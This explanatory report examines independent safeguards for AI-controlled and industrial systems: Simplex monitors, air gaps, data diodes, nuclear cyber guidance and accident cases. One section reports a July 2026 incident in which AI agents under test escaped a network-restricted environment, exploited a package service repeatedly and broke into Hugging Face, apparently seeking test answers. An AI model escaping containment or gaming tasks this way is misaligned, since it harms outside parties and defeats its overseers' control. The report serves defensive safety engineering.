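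The safety layer relies on the learned system for lane boundaries, which makes it less independent. It brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards for cars and aircraft prohibit a safety layer from using unverified information like this. They argue that it is acceptable if the information comes from a function, such as lane detection, that neither feeds the AI's obstacle detector nor depends on it. They forbid using anything that feeds the detector, because one fault could then make both the AI and its safeguard miss an obstacle.

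They tested the lane link in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each case:

| Design | Collisions with a missed obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished past a missed obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With the lane link | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lane information removed much of the needless braking. But Bansal and colleagues assumed throughout that the lane detection was correct, so the tests don't measure the risk of sharing it.

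Their mathematics does give the cost, for the case where lane detection and the AI's obstacle detection fail together. They write f₁ for the probability that a lane fault alone causes a system failure, f₂ for the probability that a missed obstacle does so if nothing corrects it, and f₃ for the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If both functions have failed, the probability of a system failure is:

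- learned system alone: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂
- Perception Simplex: f₁
- with the lane link: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on the values. In an invented example where f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the three results are 0.91, 0.10 and about 0.51, so the lane link makes a failure about five times as likely as under Perception Simplex. They also point out, correctly, that neither design guarantees safety when both functions fail, so the practical question is how often both fail.

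Two functions may fail together more often than the independence condition suggests. Under that condition, functions are independent if neither feeds the other, but they can still share a cause of failure. In the test car, one network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and laser scanner, so low sun could spoil both. The condition forbids the safety layer from using a shared image-processing stage directly, but allows it to use lane boundaries from that stage. Under the IEC's stricter definition of independence, using those lane boundaries would still need evidence from real driving.

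### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Unlike research robots, the F-16 fighter has a long service record with a similar safeguard. The US Air Force began fitting the aircraft with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. Here the untrusted controller is the pilot, who may be distracted, disoriented or unconscious after a hard turn.

The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. Its only fallback is to roll the wings level and pull up at about five times the force of gravity. As with the robot and the wall, the system calculates when this manoeuvre is about to become too late, then flies it and returns control to the pilot. The designers made it wait until nearly the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

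Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, had credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots by the early 2020s. Cockpit footage published in 2016 shows one of these cases, in which a student pilot passed out in a turn and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

This is good evidence that an automatic takeover can work in a machine that can't stop, but weaker evidence about AI controllers. A conscious pilot is also trying to avoid the ground, so demands on the system are rare, whereas a badly trained AI might fly towards the edge of the recoverable set every day. A count of rescues also omits the times the system should have acted and didn't, so it isn't enough to calculate a probability of failure on demand. The system also relies on its map and the aircraft's position estimate, either of which can be wrong.

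### What can a monitor watch?

In all of these designs, the monitor tracks where the machine is going. In its work for the British nuclear regulator, Adelard describes three kinds of monitor for an AI, which differ in what they observe.

**Environment monitors** check that the AI is working in the conditions it was built for. A robot that steers by camera might have one that stops it in poor light. Designers often describe these conditions only in general terms, which makes them hard to check. It is easy to check whether a pressure is below 10 bar, but judging whether an image shows "adequate lighting" may be too hard for any current program to do reliably. The AI's real limits also depend on its training data, which may include few examples of some permitted conditions. Adelard suggests narrowing the permitted conditions until a simple device can check them, or changing the surroundings.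 A warehouse could install more lamps and an ordinary light meter. Allowing only inputs that engineers have already tested would be safer still, but the AI's ability to handle new inputs would then go unused.

**Health monitors** look inside the AI for signs that it is uncertain. Many models can give a confidence score with each answer. Adelard warns against treating this score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations, since it usually comes from the model itself and can be wrong for the same reasons as the answer. Nesti and colleagues mention attacks in which tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, make a network give a wrong answer with very high confidence. A health monitor would miss these cases. It can still be useful for handing over early when the score is low, but a high score is not a good reason to leave the AI in charge.

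**Behaviour monitors** check the AI's outputs or their effects, as a Simplex monitor does. They can catch errors from any cause because they don't have to identify why a command is wrong. But nobody can list every wrong output of a complex model, so the usual approach is to define a safe range and block everything outside it, which makes the AI somewhat less useful. For some tasks, conventional software can instead test a whole plan before anyone uses it, for example by running it on a simulated copy of the plant. An AI that usually produces bad plans could still be useful if the test reliably picks out the good ones.

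A behaviour monitor also protects only against the faults its designers thought to check for. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a simulated car that received faulty orders to skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or take routes it had too little fuel to finish. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving dangers such as collisions detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed 44 per cent of its missions, the same as with no monitor.

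Tsai and Hariri then had the monitor check the mission rules as well. A version that checked only the current situation detected trouble in 41 per cent of runs, but the success rate stayed at 44 per cent because it usually reacted too late to save the mission. A version that predicted the effects of each command raised the rate to 73 per cent. A monitor can therefore miss the last moment to switch in a mission, just as it can in front of a wall. Even the best version detected trouble in only 59 per cent of runs, and the car still entered restricted areas in some of them.

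### If the monitor has to be learned

According to Adelard, some tasks are so complex that only another AI can monitor them. For example, no simple rule can decide whether a camera image resembles the training data. Researchers have built detectors for unfamiliar inputs, but these are trained on the same kind of data as the AI they monitor and have many of the same weaknesses. Adelard advises against relying on them heavily for now. Nesti and colleagues mention the related option of training a neural network to estimate the recoverable set itself, and recommend certifying the network before a monitor uses it. Someone would then have to verify a neural network, which is the problem Simplex was meant to avoid.

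A designer can limit the damage from a learned monitor's missed dangers by letting it trigger the fallback but not block it. For example, a simple monitor might miss 1 danger in 100 and a learned one 1 in 10. If either can trigger the fallback, the pair misses at most 1 in 100, and only 1 in 1,000 if they fail independently. But if the learned monitor must agree before the fallback acts, the pair misses at least 1 in 10, because the learned monitor can block the simple one.

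A learned monitor that can only add interventions therefore never makes the machine miss more dangers, although it can cause more needless stops. By contrast, the lane link in Synergistic Simplex lets learned lane boundaries turn an emergency stop into a gentle slowing. This makes the car much more useful, but an error in the boundaries can cancel protection that the car would otherwise have had.

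*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the largest models away from the controls. Foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, would help a vehicle interpret its surroundings and draft plans. They would pass this on as explicit lists of objects, positions and uncertainties, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, and conventional software could check the lists. A Simplex layer would run underneath. The proposal is a research agenda with no test results yet. The monitor would have something simpler to check than a camera image, but the check would miss any pedestrian left off the list.

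### When stopping is unsafe

Braking works as a fallback for a warehouse robot because a stationary robot does little harm. An aircraft in flight or a car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot safely stop, so its fallback has to keep it running with fewer functions. Tsai and Hariri's fallback slows the simulated car and keeps it in its lane. The F-16's fallback makes the aircraft climb, but somebody still has to fly it afterwards.

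Reduced-function control is harder to guarantee than a stop because the trusted controller has to work for much longer. A brake has to work for a few seconds, while a fallback that flies a damaged aircraft to a runway needs sensors, power and working control surfaces for perhaps an hour. A fault in any of these during that time can make the fallback fail, so sharing them with the main controller is a bigger risk than it is for a simple stop.

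The recoverable set also has to account for everything the fallback will use up. Suppose a delivery drone is 3 kilometres from its base and has a trusted controller that flies home at 10 m/s and lands. The flight takes 300 seconds and the landing another 60, so the monitor must switch while the battery has at least 360 seconds left. A headwind of 4 m/s cuts the drone's ground speed to 6 m/s and lengthens the trip to 560 seconds. If the monitor is set for still air and switches with 360 seconds left, the drone will come down about a kilometre from home. A second landing site halfway would help more than a better controller, because the fallback would not have to work for as long.

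Some processes can be reduced in stages before they stop. A car, for example, can slow down, move to the hard shoulder and then stop. Each stage needs its own recoverable set, and designers have to check the changes between stages as carefully as the stages themselves. The delivery robot with two fallbacks broke its limit during such a change.

### Handing over to people

When no automatic fallback can work, a person has to take over. Official advice on AI in industrial plants also includes a return to manual control, and the Space Shuttle's astronauts had to switch to their backup software themselves. The person first needs enough time to act. If someone takes five seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and brake, the robot at 2 m/s travels 10 metres before it starts to slow, and its stopping distance grows from 2.4 metres to 12. A car at a motorway speed of 30 m/s would travel 150 metres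 in that time.

A person is therefore a poor replacement for the automatic switch, but can be a good choice for handling what happens after it acts. The trip on the vessel closes the inlet within seconds, and an operator then has hours to find the fault and decide whether to restart. Adelard distinguishes between an AI that acts only on request, one that needs a person's approval for important decisions, and one that a person only supervises. Adelard considers the approval arrangement the most realistic for nuclear sites, but notes that it may not suit systems that must decide quickly.

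Supervising an AI also changes how operators respond to it. Adelard warns that they may trust it too much after it has done well on easy cases, or ignore it if it raises too many false alarms. Either habit lengthens the delay in the stopping formula, and designers can't measure this effect as they would measure a brake.

Manual control worked well in Ukraine after attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity distribution companies on 23 December 2015. The companies could no longer rely on their remote control systems, so they sent crews to the substations to close the circuit breakers by hand, and restored the supply within hours. They kept running parts of the network manually for weeks.

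The crews succeeded because the breakers had local controls that worked without the computers, and enough people knew how to use them. The network could also stay in its failed state for several hours without getting worse, although customers had no electricity in midwinter. A company that removes the local controls to save money, or keeps only enough staff for remote operation, loses this fallback even if its emergency plan still lists it.

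Skills can disappear in the same way. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work in which operators used to practise, and leaves them to step in when conditions are unusually difficult. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft handling had held up fairly well, even with little recent practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

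A study of 16 pilots can't show how fast a plant operator's skills would fade, but it suggests what to practise. An operator who takes over from an AI needs to work out what state the process is in, often from instruments that may have caused the handover. A drill that only asks staff to close a valve by hand doesn't practise this harder task.

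## What does an air gap protect, and how does it fail?

The attackers in Ukraine could not reach the local controls that the crews used to restore power. An automatic safeguard can have the same advantage. If no signal can travel from the main controller or the internet to the trip on the example vessel, nobody can use the network to raise the trip's 9.2 bar limit or switch the trip off. An air gap is the strictest form of this separation. People also use the term for weaker forms, which fail more easily.

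### Four ways to keep a command out

Suppose an intruder, or a faulty AI in the control loop, sends the trip a command to raise its limit from 9.2 to 12 bar.

| Separation | What stops the command | What would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Software setting | a rule on a computer or platform that both sides use | the rule, the software that enforces it, or a permitted service that could pass the command on |
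| Firewall | a separate device that checks messages against a list of rules | one of the rules, the firewall's own software, or the belief that no other cable goes round it |
| Data diode | the link has no hardware for carrying a signal inwards | the physical arrangement: someone would have to rebuild the link, add another or bring the command in by hand |
| Air gap | there is no link | the physical arrangement: someone would have to add a link or bring the command in by hand |

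A software setting and a firewall both depend on correct software and correct rules. The firewall is usually better because it runs on its own device, so a fault in the controller doesn't disable it. But it is designed to let some messages through, and a permitted message can still be harmful. Engineers can set a firewall to block everything inbound, but a single later edit can undo that without visibly changing the cabinet. Somebody has to change the hardware at the cabinet to undo the protection of a data diode.

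OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* calls diodes "immune to software-based remote attacks". OPSWAT sells diodes, but the claim is fair for the link itself. The equipment behind the diode can still receive bad software by other routes.

### How a data diode works

A fibre-optic connection usually has two strands of glass, one for each direction, with a light source and a light sensor at both ends. *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems* describes how engineers make a one-way link, called a data diode, by physically disconnecting either the transmitting or the receiving side. On the vessel, the trip's end of the link would have only a light source and the controller's end only a sensor, so no program on the controller could send the trip anything over that link.

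A diode's direction has to suit its purpose. Armed forces often use diodes to protect secrets, by letting data into a classified network and none out. A safeguard needs to let data out and none in. If someone installed the vessel's diode backwards, commands could reach the trip and its status could not get out.

Because a diode carries nothing back, the trip cannot confirm that a message arrived. Many common network protocols depend on replies, so they don't work over a diode. A more elaborate device, the unidirectional gateway, typically has a computer on each side of the diode. The inner computer gives the plant's equipment the replies it needs and sends the data across, and the outer one passes the data on to users. A simpler system can number its messages and send each one several times, so that the receiver can detect any gaps. It can also send a regular signal to show that it is working.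 If that signal stops, staff know that something is wrong, but they may have to visit the cabinet to find out what.

The trip can send its status to the controller, such as a signal that it has acted, with little risk. If that status is wrong, the controller may respond badly, but the shutdown valve will still close at 9.2 bar. A wrong message sent to the trip could change its limit or stop it from acting.

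An incoming signal is much less dangerous if it can only trigger the trip. For example, the wires from an emergency stop button can close the shutdown valve but can't hold it open. Someone who gained control of those wires could stop the plant repeatedly, which is expensive and may tempt staff to bypass the trip, but they couldn't disable the protection directly.

### What the US nuclear regulator advises

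A 2009 rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires US nuclear plants to protect the digital systems they use for safety, security and emergency preparedness from cyber attack. According to the inspector general of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC OIG, 2026), each plant must have a cyber security plan that the commission has approved, and plants typically base it on one of two guides. Diodes and air gaps come from the guidance rather than the rule, but a plant that writes them into its approved plan has to follow that plan.

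NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023) announced the release of the current edition of the agency's own guide in February 2023. A 2022 draft of that edition describes an acceptable site as five security levels, one inside another. Safety systems belong at Level 4, the innermost. Data may flow only outwards, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. The NRC prefers to enforce this with hardware that has a transmitter on the more secure side and a receiver on the other.

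The diode at the Level 4 boundary does not separate the systems inside it, so it would not isolate the reactor's protection system from a main controller that the plant also put at Level 4. The draft includes a stricter option, digital isolation, in which a device has no digital path to any other device. The NRC considers that this meets many of the rule's requirements. Such a device can still use analogue signals, such as a voltage on a wire, so the vessel's trip could have a wired stop button and a status lamp in the control room without any network.

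A diode alone is not enough to comply. The NRC warns that an attacker can bypass it through suppliers, portable media, wireless links or physical access, so plants also need ways to detect and reverse unauthorised changes. According to a Sandia National Laboratories study for the NRC, the plans of operating US plants prohibit wireless links between security levels that a diode isolates.

The approach for newer plants is more flexible. NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft for public comment, includes diodes as one device that designers may use to limit a network's boundary. Under the draft, designers should put the most critical systems in simple zones, where staff can spot unusual activity more easily. If a plant uses AI, autonomous operation or remote operation, its owner would have to analyse attack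 scenarios and confirm that the network design is still sufficient. The guide for existing reactors may change too, since NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists a new draft from June 2026.

### The case for isolating a safeguard

An air gap blocks remote attacks, including those that use flaws nobody has found yet. A firewall's owner has to fix each flaw before someone uses it, but an intruder can't send anything to a trip that has no connection, however bad its software is.

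An air gap is also easier to inspect than a firewall. The NRC's 2022 draft advises plants to trace every communication cable from a protected device to its far end, and to check what the device shares with power, ventilation and fire-suppression systems. A technician can do this for a safety trip with a handful of wires, but checking that several hundred firewall rules are all correct, and will stay correct, is much harder.

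Isolation can also reduce what a designer has to prove. An early draft of the NRC's *Highly Integrated Control Rooms* requires reviewers to examine the configuration and software specifications of safety systems that exchange data with other systems, and sometimes their code. Safety systems that don't communicate with each other are exempt from most of this review if they have no link to non-safety equipment, or only a simple one-way link. In 2023, the NRC incorporated the final guidance into its general guide on computers in safety systems.

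Erik Vaughan, a cyber security entrepreneur, argues that AI has strengthened the case for air gaps. In a 2026 conference talk that the Czech magazine Computertrends reported, he said that firewalls had always relied on an unstated assumption that few people could find the one badly configured machine in a network, and that even they would need weeks. AI agents can now search much faster, so operators can no longer count on a mistake staying hidden.

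Even rare intrusions matter if they can reach both the controller and the trip, because in the earlier calculation the accident rate doubled when 1 per cent of the controller's failures also disabled the trip. An intruder who takes over the controller may then attack the trip if the two share a network, so removing that connection removes one way they can fail together.

### What still crosses the gap

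People still have to calibrate and repair an isolated trip in person, and occasionally install new software on it. The NRC's 2026 draft lists five pathways to a device: physical access, wired links, wireless links, the supply chain, and portable media or mobile devices. An air gap closes only the wired and wireless ones. On the vessel, a technician might check the trip's settings with a laptop that was on the office network the day before, or a supplier might deliver a replacement logic unit that already contains an altered program.

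Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, crossed an air gap and reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to most accounts, someone carried it in on removable media, knowingly or not. Analysts estimate that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. While the centrifuges were failing, the operators' screens showed normal readings.

The air gap made the attack slower and harder, but the plant had too little protection behind it. A plant that relies on isolation also needs some instruments whose readings don't pass through the main controller. For example, a vibration gauge wired to its own dial could have shown the operators that their screens were wrong.

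In January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that spread across the internet by copying itself, got into the network of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. It disabled a display of safety readings for nearly five hours and the plant's process computer for about six. The reactor was already shut down, and the operators still had analogue instruments that the worm could not affect.

The plant's firewall would have blocked the worm, but a contractor's connection to the company's network bypassed it. Nobody had aimed the worm at a nuclear plant. The case supports the NRC's advice to trace cables, because reviewing the firewall's rules would not have revealed that connection. It also supports keeping some instruments that don't need a computer.

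The TRITON malware, which investigators found at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017, is a more direct warning because the intruders attacked the safeguard itself, reaching the controllers of the plant's safety instrumented system. The malware caused some of these controllers to detect a fault and shut down the plant, and the attack injured nobody. If it had gone undetected, the intruders might have been able to leave the plant running with safety trips that would not work.

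The Saudi plant had separate safety controllers, but the intruders could use the plant's networks to reach the engineering computer that programmed them. The controllers also had a physical key switch to block program changes, but someone had left it in the position that allowed them. A key that an operator must turn at the cabinet gives much of the protection of an air gap at little cost, provided that someone checks its position. An alarm for a key left in the wrong position could go out through a data diode.

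The fail-safe design shut the plant down when the controllers gave conflicting readings of their own state. Investigators later linked an earlier shutdown to the same intruders. Staff had treated it as an equipment fault, so they missed a chance to discover the attack.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The environment isolated the AI rather than a safeguard, but the incident shows that the protection isolation provides depends heavily on the kind of separation used.

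OpenAI's technical report shows that the environment had no air gap. The agents ran in containers, which use software to keep programs apart on shared computers. OpenAI controlled each container's network access through settings that varied by task. Many agents could also get software packages from a shared internal service, so that they would not have to contact public sites directly.

When one agent tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. Agents then got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI concludes that they were looking for the answers to their test tasks. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI linked it to its agents.

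Vaughan describes the isolation as an "internet off" setting on a shared cloud computer. This simplifies the setup somewhat, since OpenAI used several controls and allowed some tasks limited access, but he is right that it was not an air gap. With a configured restriction, a path exists and software blocks certain traffic along it. If a command could get through when all the software on the path did the worst thing it could, the separation depends on a rule rather than an air gap.

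The events before the break-in show how hard it is to keep a permitted path safe. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the test environment. Staff traced it to agents misusing the package service but advised that the test did not need to stop, advice that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, so it shut the service down. Early on 6 July, it brought a rebuilt version online with the known flaw blocked. Less than 48 hours later, agents got back on the internet through a different flaw, because the service still connected them to the outside.

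An air gap would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. But they also gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research network, and a gap around that whole network would have left those parts within their reach. An air gap would also have required staff to load every software package in advance.

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that access to a caching proxy, which fetches and stores outside files, was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says that some tasks needed packages or web pages and that its controls balanced security with usefulness. But it later removed the package service from the environment, which at least partly supports Keirstead's view.

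OpenAI has since put high-risk agents behind two layers of network controls, one around each agent's own environment and another around the wider cluster. It also prevents workloads from changing their own network boundaries. Both layers are still configured restrictions, but an agent now has to get past both. How much the second layer adds depends on whether its weaknesses differ from the first's, as with two channels of a trip system.

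OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. Under this rule, uncertainty about the 27 June alarm would have been a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alarm.

### What isolation costs

An air gap slows updates. Suppose a supplier finds a bug that can freeze the trip's logic, and the company has the same trip at 60 sites. It could install the fix over a network in a day. Two teams that can each visit three sites a week would need ten weeks, and some of the trips would still have the bug during that time.

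Each update can also bring something harmful across the gap. Under the NRC's 2022 draft, plants should check that an update contains no known malware and wasn't altered on the way. Those checks can miss new malware, so having few updates helps. A trip with one fixed rule may need new software once in five years. A safeguard that uses a trained model updated every month would have 60 times as many crossings and lose much of the benefit of isolation.

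Without remote diagnosis, faults last longer. The single-channel trip in the earlier example misses about 0.0088 of demands because a fault can stay hidden until the annual test. Suppose the trip's self-checks can detect 60 per cent of these faults, and a repair takes three days once someone knows. If a diode carries the results out, staff learn of those faults immediately, and the trip misses only about 0.0036 of demands. With a complete air gap, the results appear only on the cabinet. If a technician checked it weekly, the figure would be close to 0.0036, but at a remote site visited once a year it would stay at 0.0088.

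For a safeguard, a diode is therefore often better than a complete air gap. The trip's readings are no longer secret, which seldom matters, but staff can see them and nobody can send commands in through the diode.

A diode doesn't solve the problem of outdated limits. Suppose an inspection finds corrosion in the vessel's wall and engineers lower its maximum pressure from 10 bar to 9. The trip will still act at 9.2 bar. It has no fault and will pass its annual test, but the vessel could now burst before the trip acts. Someone has to remember to change the setting at the trip's cabinet. Through a diode, the trip can report its limit to an outside computer, which can compare it with the engineers' records and raise an alarm if they differ, but the computer can't change the setting.

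Some safe limits change too quickly for a person to update them on site. Nobody can reset the delivery robot's monitor every time the floor gets wet, so an isolated monitor would need its own grip sensor or a permanently cautious limit. The NRC recognises that security can interfere with safety in other ways too, and says a plant should find an alternative to any security measure that slows a safety system unacceptably or makes it too complex.

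### Rare air gaps and a proposal to build more

Some practitioners doubt that many plants have real air gaps. Benjamin Bachmann, who directs information security at the industrial services company Bilfinger, calls the air gap "the unicorn of industrial security" in Help Net Security's *The air gap is a myth and other OT security truths*. In his experience, people typically believe a plant has an air gap until someone opens a cabinet and finds a forgotten mobile-network modem. This is one person's view, but he works with refineries, chemical plants and energy infrastructure.

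Bachmann plans for connected networks by dividing them into zones and monitoring the traffic between zones. Old industrial equipment repeats the same exchanges for decades, so new traffic stands out. The NRC prefers simple zones for the same reason. Bachmann keeps controller settings and project files offline so that a plant can restart after an attack. He also warns against a response plan that can only halt production, because an attacker could stop the plant by triggering the plan.

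Vaughan wants operators to disconnect the systems whose takeover could endanger many lives. These include the controls for electricity grids, water supplies and air traffic, as well as the systems for emergency dispatch, national payments and weapons command. Dedicated lines would connect sites that need to communicate, and data diodes would let data out where necessary. He would also ban AI from controlling anything inside these networks, since an air gap can't protect a plant from something its owner has installed. An AI outside could still read exported data, and Vaughan cites joint guidance from CISA and other agencies for this arrangement.

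Much of Vaughan's evidence supports Bachmann's point. He cites an attack in late July 2026 on more than 30 small water systems in Minnesota, whose controllers used mobile modems with default passwords. He also cites a CISA report on election systems, in which the air gap was often only assumed and testers took full control of networks within hours or days. Both agree that many critical systems have connections they shouldn't have. Bachmann expects such connections to keep appearing and designs around them, while Vaughan thinks operators can remove them.

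Vaughan concedes that isolation didn't stop Stuxnet, but says an attack that a machine could otherwise cause by accident needs a person, a plan and physical presence when there is an air gap. This is true of a targeted attack, but an ordinary virus on a technician's laptop can cross a gap without any plan. He also overstates the NRC's rule for reactor safety systems when he says it requires a diode or an air gap. The rule leaves the method to each plant's approved plan.

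The larger difficulty is that many of the systems on his list need two-way communication over long distances. A grid control room receives readings from hundreds of substations and sends commands back. Dedicated lines would take this traffic off the internet, and Vaughan points out that power companies own so much spare fibre that they rent it out. But these lines would form a private network, not an air gap, and an intruder who got into one substation could try to reach the others.

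Disconnecting control systems from other networks doesn't guarantee supply. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline stopped delivering fuel in the eastern United States after an attack on its business computers, although the attackers hadn't taken over the pipeline's controls. Vaughan takes this as a reason to isolate the systems that could cause physical harm instead of trying to isolate everything.

A safeguard is much easier to isolate than a control room because it needs little information. The relief valve on the vessel has no connection, and a hard-wired trip needs only its own sensor, logic and valve. A small water company that can't give up remote control of its pumps could still fit a chlorine pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, whatever command the pump receives.

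## How do separate safeguards go wrong?

A trip that no intruder can reach may still fail to act when the pressure rises, or act when nothing is wrong. Making one failure less likely often makes the other more likely. Lowering the example vessel's trip limit from 9.2 bar to 8.5 bar would give the shutdown valve more time to close, but normal swings around the working pressure of 8 bar would then stop the plant more often.

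### Dormant failures and proof tests

Engineers call hidden faults, such as a seized shutdown valve, dormant failures. A main controller has fewer of them because it is in constant use. If the control valve sticks, the pressure drifts and somebody usually notices.

Plants look for dormant failures with proof tests. On the vessel, a technician disconnects the trip's transmitter from the gas, uses a hand pump to raise the pressure on it to 9.2 bar, and checks that the shutdown valve closes fully. This tests the transmitter, the logic and the valve together, but not the narrow tube that connects the transmitter to the vessel, so it would miss a plug of wax there.

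A full test stops the flow of gas, so plants do it rarely. Between full tests, some plants move the valve a tenth of the way and back while production continues. This partial test reveals a seized valve, but it can't show whether the valve would close tightly.

The single-channel trip in the earlier calculation fails on 0.88% of demands if a yearly test finds every hidden fault. The other rows below use invented percentages.

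| Testing | Chance of missing a demand |
|---|---|
| Perfect test every year | 0.0088 |
| The same, plus a monthly partial test that finds 60% of hidden faults | 0.0039 |
| Yearly test that misses 10% of faults, which then last until a ten-year overhaul | 0.017 |
| Perfect yearly test, after which technicians leave the trip disabled 1 time in 50 | 0.029 |

A test that overlooks one fault in ten nearly doubles the failure probability, because the overlooked faults last so long. The failure probability in the last row is even higher, and more frequent testing barely reduces it. Testing every three months would cut the contribution from ordinary faults to about 0.002, but each test would still have a 1 in 50 chance of leaving the trip disabled, so the total would stay above 0.02. The remedy is a separate check, preferably by a second person, that the trip is back in service.

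### Buncefield

A test left a safeguard disabled at Buncefield, an oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, describes two protections on the depot's Tank 912. A gauge sent the petrol level to the control room and sounded alarms. An independent high-level switch, set above the alarm levels, was supposed to close the valves on the incoming pipelines automatically.

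Petrol began flowing into the tank on the evening of 10 December 2005. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck. All three of its alarms relied on its reading, so none of them sounded, and the supervisors usually waited for an alarm before acting. The switch did nothing either, and by 5:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. A cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 6:01. More than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

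The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank and set off the alarm circuit. Lowering it was useful only on tanks where the same model of switch detected a low level. On Tank 912, lowering it disabled the switch. A padlock was meant to hold the lever level in normal use, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not explained this clearly. The installer, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. After the periodic tests, the lever was either down or free to fall, so the switch could stop working soon after passing a test.

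TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from going below level. The pin is better than a padlock because it works even if nobody on site knows what it is for. It prevents only one kind of failure, though, so plants still have to test the rest of the switch and the valves it closes.

Other protections at Buncefield also had faults. The control-room screen showed a red emergency stop button that nobody had connected, and several supervisors didn't know this. Even safeguards with no moving parts need inspection. The walls around the tanks, which were supposed to hold spilled fuel, leaked at their joints and where pipes passed through them. Staff had seen one of these enclosures leak before the accident, but nobody had repaired it.

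### The factory brakes on Uber's test car

Nobody at Buncefield meant to disable the switch. In Tempe, Arizona, Uber deliberately turned off a safeguard that worked.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Volvo had fitted the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking systems that could detect pedestrians. These were active when a person drove, but were switched off whenever Uber's software took control. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the two companies' reasons. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between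 braking commands from two systems.

Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded its record of her movement at each change. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to then hold back braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the human operator took over. It didn't alert the operator during that second. When the second ended, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard when braking could reduce the force of a crash but not prevent it.

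Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. If the operator had not reacted, the car would still have missed the woman in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

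These results come from the company that made the brakes, and they assume perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walks in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at slightly over 43 mph, the top speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking was meant to work. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal. The NTSB concludes that the factory system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe, and this evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

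Removing only the one-second pause would have helped much less. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began. Uber also limited how quickly its software could increase braking, to an extra 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation using that limit, the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph even if braking had started at once. Uber later quadrupled the limit, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

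After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict with Volvo's system by moving its radars to a different frequency and working out with Volvo which system's emergency braking should take priority in which circumstances. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, both systems were active. Uber had also removed the pause, and it reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was then driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this result is weak evidence of how often the software would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

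### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries killed three allied aircrew. A Patriot battery combines radar, computers and interceptor missiles, and its main task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. On 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier (The Register, 2004).

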